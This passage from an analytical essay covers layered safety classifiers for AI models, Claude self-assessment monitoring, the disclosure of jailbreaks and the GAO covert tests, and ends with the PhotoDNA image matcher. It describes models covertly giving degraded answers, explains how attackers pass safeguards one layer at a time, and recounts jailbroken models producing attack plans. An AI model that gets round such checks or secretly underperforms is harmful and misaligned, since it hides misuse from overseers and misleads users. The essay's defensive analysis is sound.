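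In a successor published a year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that separate input and output classifiers missed some harmful exchanges because each checked only half of the exchange, and the halves can look harmless separately. They replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the question. To reduce the compute this required, they first added a lighter classifier that passed only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. They then replaced the lighter classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while writing, which adds almost no compute.

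In the table, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The compute figures are relative to the older design.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
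| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system faced about 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The evidence that it is more robust than the older design is weaker than the rates suggest, because the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate. This comparison is imperfect, since the questions and rewards changed between tests. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version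 that screened first with a low-compute classifier, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

When the first stage passes only suspicious exchanges onwards, the second can correct its false alarms but never sees the exchanges it misses, so the arrangement isn't quite defence in depth. The owner therefore has to set the first threshold very low. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic onwards, and the system refused roughly one in 110 of those exchanges. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to a 2001 system for detecting objects in pictures, in which a first check that needed little computation rejected most of the image, leaving the rest for checks that needed more.

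For exchanges that reach the second stage, Cunningham and colleagues combine the probe's score with the classifier's. This pair did much better than a pair of ordinary classifiers, even though it used less compute. On jailbreak attempts collected from human testers, the probe and the classifier agreed less in their scores than the two classifiers did. All three had learned from similar examples, but the probe used the guarded model's internal state, while the classifiers used only the text. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to report the results, which can make a combination look better than it is, but equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair.

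Anthropic ran both studies on its own products. It published the designs, the error rates and the kinds of weakness it found, though Sharma and colleagues say they omitted some details to keep the system secure.

### Asking the model to review itself

The self-assessment detector from Zhang and colleagues adds a layer after the answer. The system appends a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude gives a priority score for reviewers, the kind of harm the request involved, if any, and whether it refused, with a one-sentence reason. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags and 94% of the high-priority ones.

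The assessment needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* ("Every chat log must pass a secret review!", 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the assessment adds less than 2% to the computation required. It also reports that larger models are much better at detecting harmful conversations. At the same false positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of them and the largest caught 96%. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the detector still caught at least 80% of fraudulent conversations.

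Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. 凤凰网 reports that one investigation using self-assessment traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single business customer, and that Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams. These cases are better evidence for an additional layer than the 78% figure is.

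Self-assessment did much worse when used to block attacks in real time. It cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see each block and try again. Anthropic therefore runs it silently, so that attackers, like people watched by Swire's hidden camera, can't tell when they have been detected. It groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety staff.

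In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that the same model gives the answer and judges it. A small separate classifier understands less, but it is isolated from whatever prompt got the main model to cooperate. Self-assessment relies on the new instruction to overcome that prompt's influence. It evidently does so fairly often, and the finding that models answer questions they can recognise as harmful suggests why. O'Shei still expects companies to keep some controls that the model's own reasoning can't override, which seems right.

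Training creates a less obvious dependence, because a stronger Claude model wrote the example assessments used to train the detector. The detector may therefore repeat that model's blind spots. If the classifier used for scoring shares them, the 78% figure can't reflect them.

### What a refusal should reveal

In tests, people have defeated layered safeguards by getting past the layers one at a time. This is much easier when they know which layer blocked an attempt. Suppose each of three independent layers lets through one in ten variants of a request. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who also learns which layer blocked it, and can work out how to pass each layer separately, may need only about 10 tries per layer, or 30 in total. Real attacks fall between these two cases, because a change that gets a request past one layer may cause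 another to block it.

Hiding which layer blocked a request is difficult because each layer's refusals look different. An instant refusal probably comes from the input classifier, and an answer that stops halfway from the output classifier. A polite explanation in the model's usual style suggests that the model was trained to refuse. To make these refusals indistinguishable, the owner would have to give them all the same message and delay, and hold back every answer until the checks were complete. That would make all users wait, which Sharma and colleagues designed their output classifier to avoid.

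An honest user, such as a nurse whose question is blocked, needs to know that it was blocked, which rule applied, and whether adding context or verifying the account would help, but doesn't need to know which layer blocked it. An attacker learns relatively little from this, since someone who asks for a poison recipe can already guess which rule was responsible. The owner can record the layer and the score internally and share them with approved testers.

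Concealing the intervention itself does much more harm. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a weaker one under the same name, and several independent organisations said they could not fully evaluate it. The covert limits on AI research help, which Anthropic soon withdrew, raised the same problem for ordinary users. Willison (2026), who objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", quotes Anthropic's estimate that the affected 0.03% of traffic would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would lower that share, but the limits could still have caused serious problems for a few customers.

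A silent flag for later review leaves the answer unchanged, so the user doesn't mistake a degraded answer for the model's best. Some users will still object to the monitoring, as the headline about secret reviews suggests. An owner can tell users that these reviews happen without publishing what triggers them.

### Sharing error data inside the company

Suppose a classifier misses 100 of 1,000 harmful test items, and the company wants to add a second one. A newer version of the same classifier misses 60 items, 50 of which are among the original 100. A cruder check of a different kind misses 120, but only 10 of those are among the original 100. Adding the newer version would still let 50 items through, while adding the cruder check would let through only 10. The company would make the wrong choice if it compared only overall error rates, so it needs to check which items each classifier misses.

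The team responsible for the first classifier therefore has to record its failures item by item and show them to the people building the next layer. Cunningham and colleagues could explain why the probe helped because they had every classifier's scores on the same 7,000 or so exchanges. A team that reports only its successes, or hides a weakness until it has a repair, withholds this information from its colleagues. The choice of test items also matters because, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) puts it, "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". If every item comes from one source, the layers may appear to cover each other's errors when they share a weakness that no item tests.

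Owners also need to check that each layer is running. If three independent layers each have a 10% miss rate, switching one off raises the combined miss rate from 0.1% to 1%. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where a layer was off, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Because the transcripts had been stored, the company could later have a Claude model check every message that people had sent in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of the conversations they reviewed could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could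 probably have got a job with one of the contractors.

A company can share all this internally without publishing any of it. Sharing is harder when different companies own the layers. A firm that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model may add its own filter, but if it doesn't know what the model's classifiers miss, its filter could easily miss the same things. The model's owner could share those details under a confidentiality agreement. When owners answer criticism of one classifier by pointing to the layers around it, as in the dispute over the image matcher PhotoDNA, they need the same evidence, because their answer holds only if those layers catch what the classifier misses.

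## Field evidence on reporting and publishing weaknesses

Experiments can measure how much secrecy slows an attacker, but not how companies and attackers behave once a weakness becomes public. Economists have studied this behaviour in the field for ordinary software since the early 2000s. There is much less field evidence on safety classifiers, partly because few reports of bypasses become public.

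### Does publication speed up repairs?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested Schneier's claim that publicity makes companies repair flaws. They combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, a coordination centre that receives reports of flaws and works with vendors on repairs. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), reported that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment.

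Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. Arora and colleagues suggest this was because CERT/CC had better contacts with vendors and gave them useful analysis. If so, this is some evidence for using a trusted go-between, though the flaws CERT/CC took on may have differed in other ways.

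Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, took a simpler look at data released by the same group, plotting how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched. The plot seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. One possible reason is that researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish. If they mostly go public after a vendor has ignored them, the published flaws will mostly be those of slow vendors, and will look slow to repair even if publicity speeds up every repair. Statistical adjustment can remove some of this distortion, but only for differences recorded in the data.

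Comparing private with public cases also introduces a bias in the other direction. A vendor who receives a private report usually knows that the finder may publish later, so the private cases already include some pressure from disclosure. The comparison therefore shows the effect of publishing now instead of perhaps later. The effect of a rule that nobody may ever publish could be much larger, and these data can't measure it.

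A patch also protects nobody until someone installs it. Murciano-Goroff, Greenstein and Zhuo studied how firms updated the software behind their websites, and found that news of a fix for a severe flaw did not prompt them to install it. This delay affects classifiers that run on customers' own machines, but not hosted ones.

### Does publication bring more attacks?

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured attacks with honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. Fourteen honeypots recorded their traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers later searched this traffic for attempts to exploit 328 flaws picked at random from a public catalogue. Searching afterwards let them also detect attacks made while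 a flaw was still secret. They found attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws.

They analysed the results in several ways. The table gives the estimated change in attacks per computer per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average change between periods, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| The same, recalculated | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Comparing each flaw with itself over time | +0.11 | +0.17 |
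| Also allowing for time since publication and patch | Rise, then gradual decline | Sharp fall, then gradual rise |

The second row corrects an apparent mistake in the paper. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the paper records this as a rise of 1.96. It also contains a few smaller slips. Recalculating from the paper's own averages cuts the effect of publication by almost two thirds and removes the benefit of patching. Even the remaining effect of 0.27 depends on one number, the 2.38 attacks a day on secret flaws in the first period, which has a standard error of 2.22.

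All the methods suggest that attacks increase after publication, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Patching appears to increase attacks under some methods and reduce them under others. In the last method, patching cuts attacks by about 31 per computer per day, but the raw data contain fewer than one a day on average, so the estimate seems to reflect the model more than the honeypot data.

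Arora and colleagues also found that a patch can alert attackers to a flaw. On average, the first attack came 40 days after an unpatched flaw was published, but only 16 days after a vendor published a flaw and its patch together. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs, and many users install it late. Repairing a hosted classifier reveals less, because attackers don't receive the old and new versions to compare, though they may notice that a bypass has stopped working.

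The paper acknowledges other limits of the honeypots. They attracted simple, indiscriminate attacks and missed those aimed at a particular organisation. They counted attempts, so they could not show whether an attack would have succeeded against a real, patched computer or how much damage it would have done.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, recorded in 2006 and 2007. They compared flaws that the finder had announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws that the finder had first reported privately. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of the firms. The total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws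 also ended sooner.

In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra warn against concluding that private reporting is better. Attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so the earlier end to attacks suggests that full disclosure also made defenders act faster. Full disclosure had a bigger effect when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. Ransbotham and Mitra add that poorer or less sophisticated parts of society may bear more of the harm from a disclosure, which an overall count of attacks would not show.

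This finding is the most useful one here for thinking about classifiers. In software, publishing weaknesses made attacks both start and end sooner. The earlier end depends on defenders having an effective response. The software result may carry over fairly well if a classifier's owner can block a whole family of bypasses after a report. If the owner can only block the published wording, attacks would start sooner and then continue with variants.

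### Faster attacks and missing comparisons

Attackers have become quicker since these studies. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reported that about 32% of the flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2025 were attacked on or before the day they entered the public catalogue, compared with about 24% in 2024. Attackers clearly did not need the publication to exploit many of these flaws, and defenders had no time to react to the publication of others. The percentages leave out flaws with no known attacks, which were the large majority in the honeypot study, so the share of all published flaws known to be attacked this early is lower.

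None of these studies could assign flaws at random to publication or secrecy, and publication tends to coincide with other events. In the honeypot study, vendors patched about 160 of the 328 flaws on the day they became public, so nobody can separate the effect of announcing those flaws from the effect of patching them. The studies also include only flaws that eventually became public, because the catalogue lists no others. They therefore omit flaws that attackers kept secret for good and flaws that nobody ever found, which are the cases that matter most to an owner considering permanent secrecy.

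Such studies were possible because software has a shared public record. The CVE catalogue gives each known flaw a number and a date, so researchers can agree on what became public and when. At least one weakness in a classifier has been catalogued this way. Entry CVE-2019-20634 describes an email filter from the security company Proofpoint that revealed enough about its scores for outsiders to build an imitation and learn how to write emails that scored better. Like entries for other software flaws, it lists the affected versions, in this case those up to September 8, 2019. Listing affected versions suits a leak of scores, which a vendor can stop, better than it suits a classifier's ordinary mistakes, because a later version may still make many of them.

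### Who accepts reports about AI models

Jailbreak reports rarely enter any public record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the reporting channels of the leading AI developers in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete ones.

| Developer | Where a researcher could report a jailbreak | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks | Must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
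| Anthropic | Similar bounty programme, plus an open, unpaid one for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 | The agreement covers only the bounty programme |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Flaw-reporting programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Bounty programme excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | None listed | Excludes jailbreaks from any flaw-reporting programme |

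The weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic's agreement barred participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without its express consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's terms stated that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). These terms are much stricter than coordinated disclosure, in which the finder stays quiet for a few months and can meanwhile warn others who are affected. The bounty agreements set no end date for the silence. It was also unclear whether someone who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models could report it to a second company after reporting it to the first.

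Confidentiality agreements address a serious danger, since a researcher who publishes a working jailbreak before the company fixes it makes it available to everyone. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Once a jailbreak is fixed, permanently withholding even a general description of it is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. There is a stronger safety case for withholding the full prompt, because a variant of it may still work.

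The agreements may also discourage well-intentioned testers. In Park and Park's model, a closed system is harder for all searchers to examine, but the difficulty mostly keeps out the good ones. A confidentiality agreement burdens only good searchers, since criminals don't sign one. When OpenAI launched a biology bounty for its GPT-5.5 model, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the agreement. One, who called the subject "very much within my areas of interest", wrote that signing it was "a lot to ask". These are only a few comments, and nobody has counted how many capable testers stay away.

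Each company also decides for itself how serious a reported jailbreak is, often by criteria it doesn't publish. A company that likes to advertise how well its models withstand attack has a reason to mark reports down, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no count of reports that a company graded too low. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Even there, the authors write, developers listen but dispute the severity, set the timetable for repairs alone, and don't promise to act. (Anthropic and several partners have since published a shared severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks.)

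In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of very harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. This is a single case, and the company may have acted on the report without answering. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the danger has passed, so it is hard to decide responsibly when to publish.

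### Why developers keep jailbreaks out of their programmes

Google treats jailbreaks differently from other flaws. It says a disclosure programme is not the right solution for them because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs people to the feedback tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

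Both claims can be true, because a developer may be able to block one class of jailbreak within days and still need years to make its models generally hard to jailbreak. Quick repairs can also have side effects, as when Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests. Google's point is a good reason not to promise a complete fix within, say, 90 days, but it does little to justify having no reporting channel. In the meantime, a developer can use a report to watch for the technique, restrict accounts or add another layer of defence.

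Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools, which seem badly suited to reporting weaknesses. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. A separate form for legal complaints includes a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both tools are designed for reporting a particular answer and have no place to describe the technique that produced it, which is what the developer most needs to know.

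Fear of lawsuits might be another reason companies stay silent. Legal scholars pointed out in 2024 that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove that a company was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI was worried about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

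Researchers also face legal risks because this kind of testing usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Many companies promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith, but the promise may not apply if the company excludes jailbreaks from its programme.

### Narrower agreements and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that each developer could make now:

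- **Narrower confidentiality agreements.** Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. They could describe their work in general terms once the developer had repaired the flaw or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- **Published grading criteria.** An outside expert should be able to tell from them whether a jailbreak counts as severe. Researchers could appeal to an independent assessor, and a company that overruled the assessor would need its leadership's approval and would have to include the case in published statistics.
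- **Permanent programmes.** Many bounties run for a month or two and cover one product or type of attack. The authors want channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- **Sharing between developers.** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to exchange information. The authors want them to use the arrangement heavily and publish how much they do.

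None of the four requires a company to publish its classifier's design or weights.

The longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. A researcher would prove their identity and submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would grade it, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix it. It would then help the researcher publish and pay them a bounty funded by the developers.

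The evidence that vendors responded faster to flaws handled by CERT/CC gives this proposal some support. But setting the waiting period would be harder than for software. Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' models, and two block it within 30 days but the third needs 150. Publishing after 90 days would leave the third company's model exposed for 60 days. Waiting for the slowest company would let any one of them delay publication. CERT/CC faces the same problem when several vendors share a flaw, but it can usually tell when a patch is finished. With a jailbreak, the companies might disagree about whether blocking the reported technique and its closest variants is enough.

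A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, making it an attractive target for theft. It could reduce this danger by deleting full prompts once developers had fixed the weaknesses, but developers would then lose examples for training future classifiers. If developers pay for the clearinghouse, its grading will need some protection from their influence.

Its published statistics might be as useful as its coordination. Under the proposal, it would report how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take. Researchers could use these records to begin studying for classifiers what Arora's group studied for software. At present, the confidentiality agreements prevent researchers from getting most of the necessary data.

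In July 2026, a group from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free program that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. It is at an early stage and can't make a developer respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that pressure from regulators and the risk of lawsuits will give developers growing reason to take part. They also say fear of lawsuits is why developers ignore reports, so that fear could either encourage or discourage taking part, perhaps depending on whether the law punishes a company more for knowing about a flaw or for failing to find out.

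### Covert tests by the US government

A government auditor can test AI models without joining a bounty programme and publish its findings without a company's permission. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026. It issued its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), on October 16 and released it to the public on November 18.

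GAO chose two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It tested two of the platforms on each, and all four produced a plan in under 12 hours. The two bomb plans named a specific building in a major city, with an exact date and time. The two grid plans named specific substations, though one suggested only a season for the attack. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were workable.

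In every test, the platforms' safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO persisted and got around them with what it calls common techniques. The systems therefore recognised at least part of what was going on. An owner who learned only that the classifier had triggered might count each test as a success.

The tests show that a bypass was possible on every platform, but not how often an attempt would succeed. Each platform faced only one scenario, so the results don't show how the four companies rank or whether safeguards were stronger for requests about bombs or the grid. GAO cautions that the time needed for a bypass could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The scenarios were also outside the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics on which Anthropic had tested its Constitutional Classifiers, so the results don't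 contradict those tests.

The covert tests showed that the platforms could be bypassed, but it is less clear how much the platforms added. GAO writes that the information in the plans "wasn't new", and that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. An attacker could therefore have done the work without AI, but many would-be attackers lack the patience or skill for weeks of research. Ten months earlier, GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) had warned that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards, and the covert tests provided four examples.

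GAO's summary names the four platforms and describes the scenarios and outcomes, but not the techniques, prompts or exact targets. It labels the results Platform A to Platform D. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO assigned the letters at random, so readers can't match a plan to a company. Since all four platforms failed, the public loses little by not knowing which company's platform produced which plan, but no company has to answer for a particular plan. Company officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety.

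GAO's summary is harder to dismiss than the vague warnings in Schneier's account, because GAO had checked that the plans would work. The summary also gives an attacker almost nothing to copy. GAO can repeat the tests to see whether the platforms have improved, but outsiders can't do so from the summary alone.

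## Case report: PhotoDNA

Microsoft has kept the design of PhotoDNA, its tool for matching child abuse images, confidential since 2009. No AI model's classifier has a record nearly as long. Outside researchers have recently begun to measure how well PhotoDNA works.

### Finding copies of known images

In 2003 the US attorney general asked the largest technology companies to propose a way of removing child abuse images from their networks. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who specialises in detecting altered images, testified to Congress that the companies did nothing for five years (Farid, 2019, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*). He joined the discussions in 2008 at Microsoft's invitation.

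The companies said that no software could reliably decide whether a picture showed a child in a sexual act, and Farid thought they were right. In an interview with Fairbrother (2021) for *Safeguarding Podcast*, Farid recalled learning from the head of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) that the centre already held millions of images its staff had confirmed as abuse, and that people kept sharing the same ones for years. Farid therefore suggested tackling the smaller problem of stopping people from sharing copies of known images.

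Microsoft Research created PhotoDNA and Farid developed it further. It compares the perceptual hash of each uploaded picture with those of confirmed abuse images. Microsoft donated the technology to NCMEC in December 2009 (Microsoft, 2009). Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. According to Farid, PhotoDNA produced more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports to NCMEC's tip line in 2018.

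Companies can use PhotoDNA free of charge, but only under licence. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, licenses the code to companies that apply. According to Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ*, a third party vets each applicant for the cloud version, which checks pictures on Microsoft's servers. The terms strictly limit attempts to attack the service, and Microsoft has never published the algorithm.

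Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* leaves out some details of systems like PhotoDNA because some are proprietary and because publishing them might make the systems less effective. Farid acknowledges that opening the software lets more researchers help improve it, but thinks it also makes evasion easier. Evasion is a greater worry for a shared matcher than for one company's classifier. More than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA, so a bypass that works against one probably works against many.

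### Servers and phones

Secrecy is easier to keep when matching happens on a company's servers, because users never receive the software and learn at most whether their picture stayed online. Testing a bypass is also dangerous, because anyone checking whether an altered abuse image will get through has to upload it to a company that may report them. In the cost formula from Debenedetti and colleagues, a flagged query might lose the attacker an account, whereas a flagged abuse image might lead to a prison sentence.

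In an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, only the sender and the recipient can see the content, so the server can't match pictures. Some governments have therefore considered client-side scanning, where the phone checks each picture before encrypting it. Billions of people would then have a copy of the matcher, and Farid warns that somebody could work out the algorithm from a copy and evade it. The phone could instead do only part of the calculation and leave the rest to the server, so users never had the whole algorithm.

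PhotoDNA's secrecy depended on more than Microsoft's servers, because many licensed organisations ran the code themselves. The software eventually leaked, giving researchers black-box access to PhotoDNA with no limit on queries and no risk of a report to the police. The leak removed much of the protection that servers provide, years before anyone published the design.

### Three studies with very different results

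Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, tested the matcher under ordinary use and deliberately left out attacks. One test used 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. After ordinary compression or resizing, PhotoDNA still recognised about 99% of the pictures at Steinebach's recommended thresholds, with no false matches. It was less reliable after some other everyday edits. Steinebach called it a solid algorithm that falls short of the extreme performance people sometimes claim for it.

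In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for errors that arise without any attack. They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and compared every pair. At the stricter end of Steinebach's range of thresholds, PhotoDNA falsely matched one pair and missed 24.1% of the pictures the researchers thought it should match. At the looser end, it falsely matched 32 pairs and missed 17.8%. A separate set of pictures without people produced no false matches.

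*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose results were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. This description let the researchers alter pictures so that PhotoDNA missed them, create false matches, and recover rough shapes from a hash. Their attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop, while earlier attacks had taken hours on several machines.

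| Study | What happened to the pictures | What the researchers had | Missed images | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinebach | Ordinary compression and resizing | Leaked software | About 1% | None |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel | Nothing | Leaked software | 18–24% | 1 to 32 pairs |
| Deryck and colleagues | Deliberate alteration | A mathematical description | Nearly all, when intended | Nearly all, when intended |

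These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Steinebach distinguishes robustness to the changes pictures normally go through from security against an adversary who targets the algorithm. A matcher can do very well on the first and fail completely on the second. Steinebach's test covers offenders who share an old file unaltered or through a messaging service that shrinks it, while Deryck's covers offenders who study how to defeat the matcher.

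The two black-box studies also disagree about misses, partly because they define a copy differently. Steinebach started with one picture and made the copies by computer, and treated matches between photographs taken moments apart as collisions between different images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for pictures that a person would consider nearly identical, including photographs in which the subject's pose had barely changed. Some of the pictures that the later study counted as missed may therefore be ones that a copy detector does not need to match.

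The disagreement about false matches comes mostly from the number of comparisons made. Steinebach's tests made roughly 100 million. Comparing 202,599 pictures with each other takes about 20.5 billion, and even at the looser threshold only about one in 640 million was a false match. At that rate, Steinebach would have had about a 15% chance of seeing any. Steinebach warned that the tests were small compared with a system that checks billions of pictures a day, and that such a system might need a stricter threshold.

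Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that their photographs, mostly frontal portraits of celebrities, are a narrow sample and may not represent real abuse images. They asked organisations with access to such images to help with a test, but none had agreed when they submitted the paper. Researchers can't lawfully assemble their own collection, so independent testing of PhotoDNA depends on the cooperation of the few organisations that hold the material, whether or not Microsoft publishes the algorithm.

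### The "1 in 50 billion" estimate

The best-known figure for PhotoDNA's accuracy is a false positive rate of 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace it to Farid's 2019 testimony, which gave an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" without explaining the calculation. In a 2023 report on the use of such tools, the European Commission wrote that the rate was "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". The Commission thus presented an approximate expectation as a tested upper limit, though neither document describes a test.

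The figure of 1 in 50 billion dates back to at least 2008, when Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up requirements for any technology that would detect abuse images. Among the requirements, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote, were that it should misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion and correctly classify at least 99% of abuse images. When Fairbrother suggested that these criteria were "set up to fail", Farid agreed, at least for software that had to recognise every abuse image. Later in the interview, Farid gave about 1 in 50 billion as PhotoDNA's actual distinctiveness. The developers may have designed PhotoDNA to meet the target and confirmed that it did, but without a published method, outsiders cannot tell whether Farid's figure was measured or simply repeats the target.

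ICMEC, an international organisation for missing and exploited children, has published a different rate, 1 in 10 billion. Steinebach mentions an NCMEC study with a claimed rate of less than 1 in 1 trillion, and suspects that the figure mixes test results with mathematical assumptions. The highest of these three estimates is 100 times the lowest.

It is also unclear whether the 50 billion counts uploaded pictures or comparisons between two pictures. The 2008 requirement reads as though it means uploaded pictures, and Farid used the figure that way before Congress when he compared it with an AI system's errors per picture. The distinction matters because a service compares each upload with every hash in its database. The table shows the difference for a service that receives a billion pictures and checks them against a hypothetical database of a million abuse images.

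| Assumed rate of false matches | False matches per billion uploads |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion uploads | 0.02 |
| 1 in 50 billion comparisons | 20,000 |
| The face study's rate at the stricter threshold | About 49,000 |
| The face study's rate at the looser threshold | About 1.6 million |

The rates in the first two rows differ by a factor of a million. For a service that received a billion pictures a day, the first rate would mean one false match every 50 days, and the second about one every four seconds.

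Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA's real false-match rate is many orders of magnitude worse than the claimed 1 in 50 billion. That follows if the claim concerns uploads. If it concerns comparisons, their result at the stricter threshold, one false match in 20.5 billion comparisons, is close to the claim. A matcher with exactly the claimed rate would produce at least one false match in a test of this size about a third of the time. Even so, the claim would be a poor guide to how many innocent users a service would flag.

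The last two rows probably overstate the problem for an ordinary service, because they are calculated as if every upload were a portrait and every database image a similar one. The third row is also based on a single pair of pictures.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also cite the false positive rate that Meta reported for 2024, 0.12% after appeals, and consider it consistent with their estimates. But a rate "after appeals" is presumably the share of flagged items that Meta later restored. The studies measured the share of harmless pictures that a matcher would flag, so the two percentages may agree only by coincidence.

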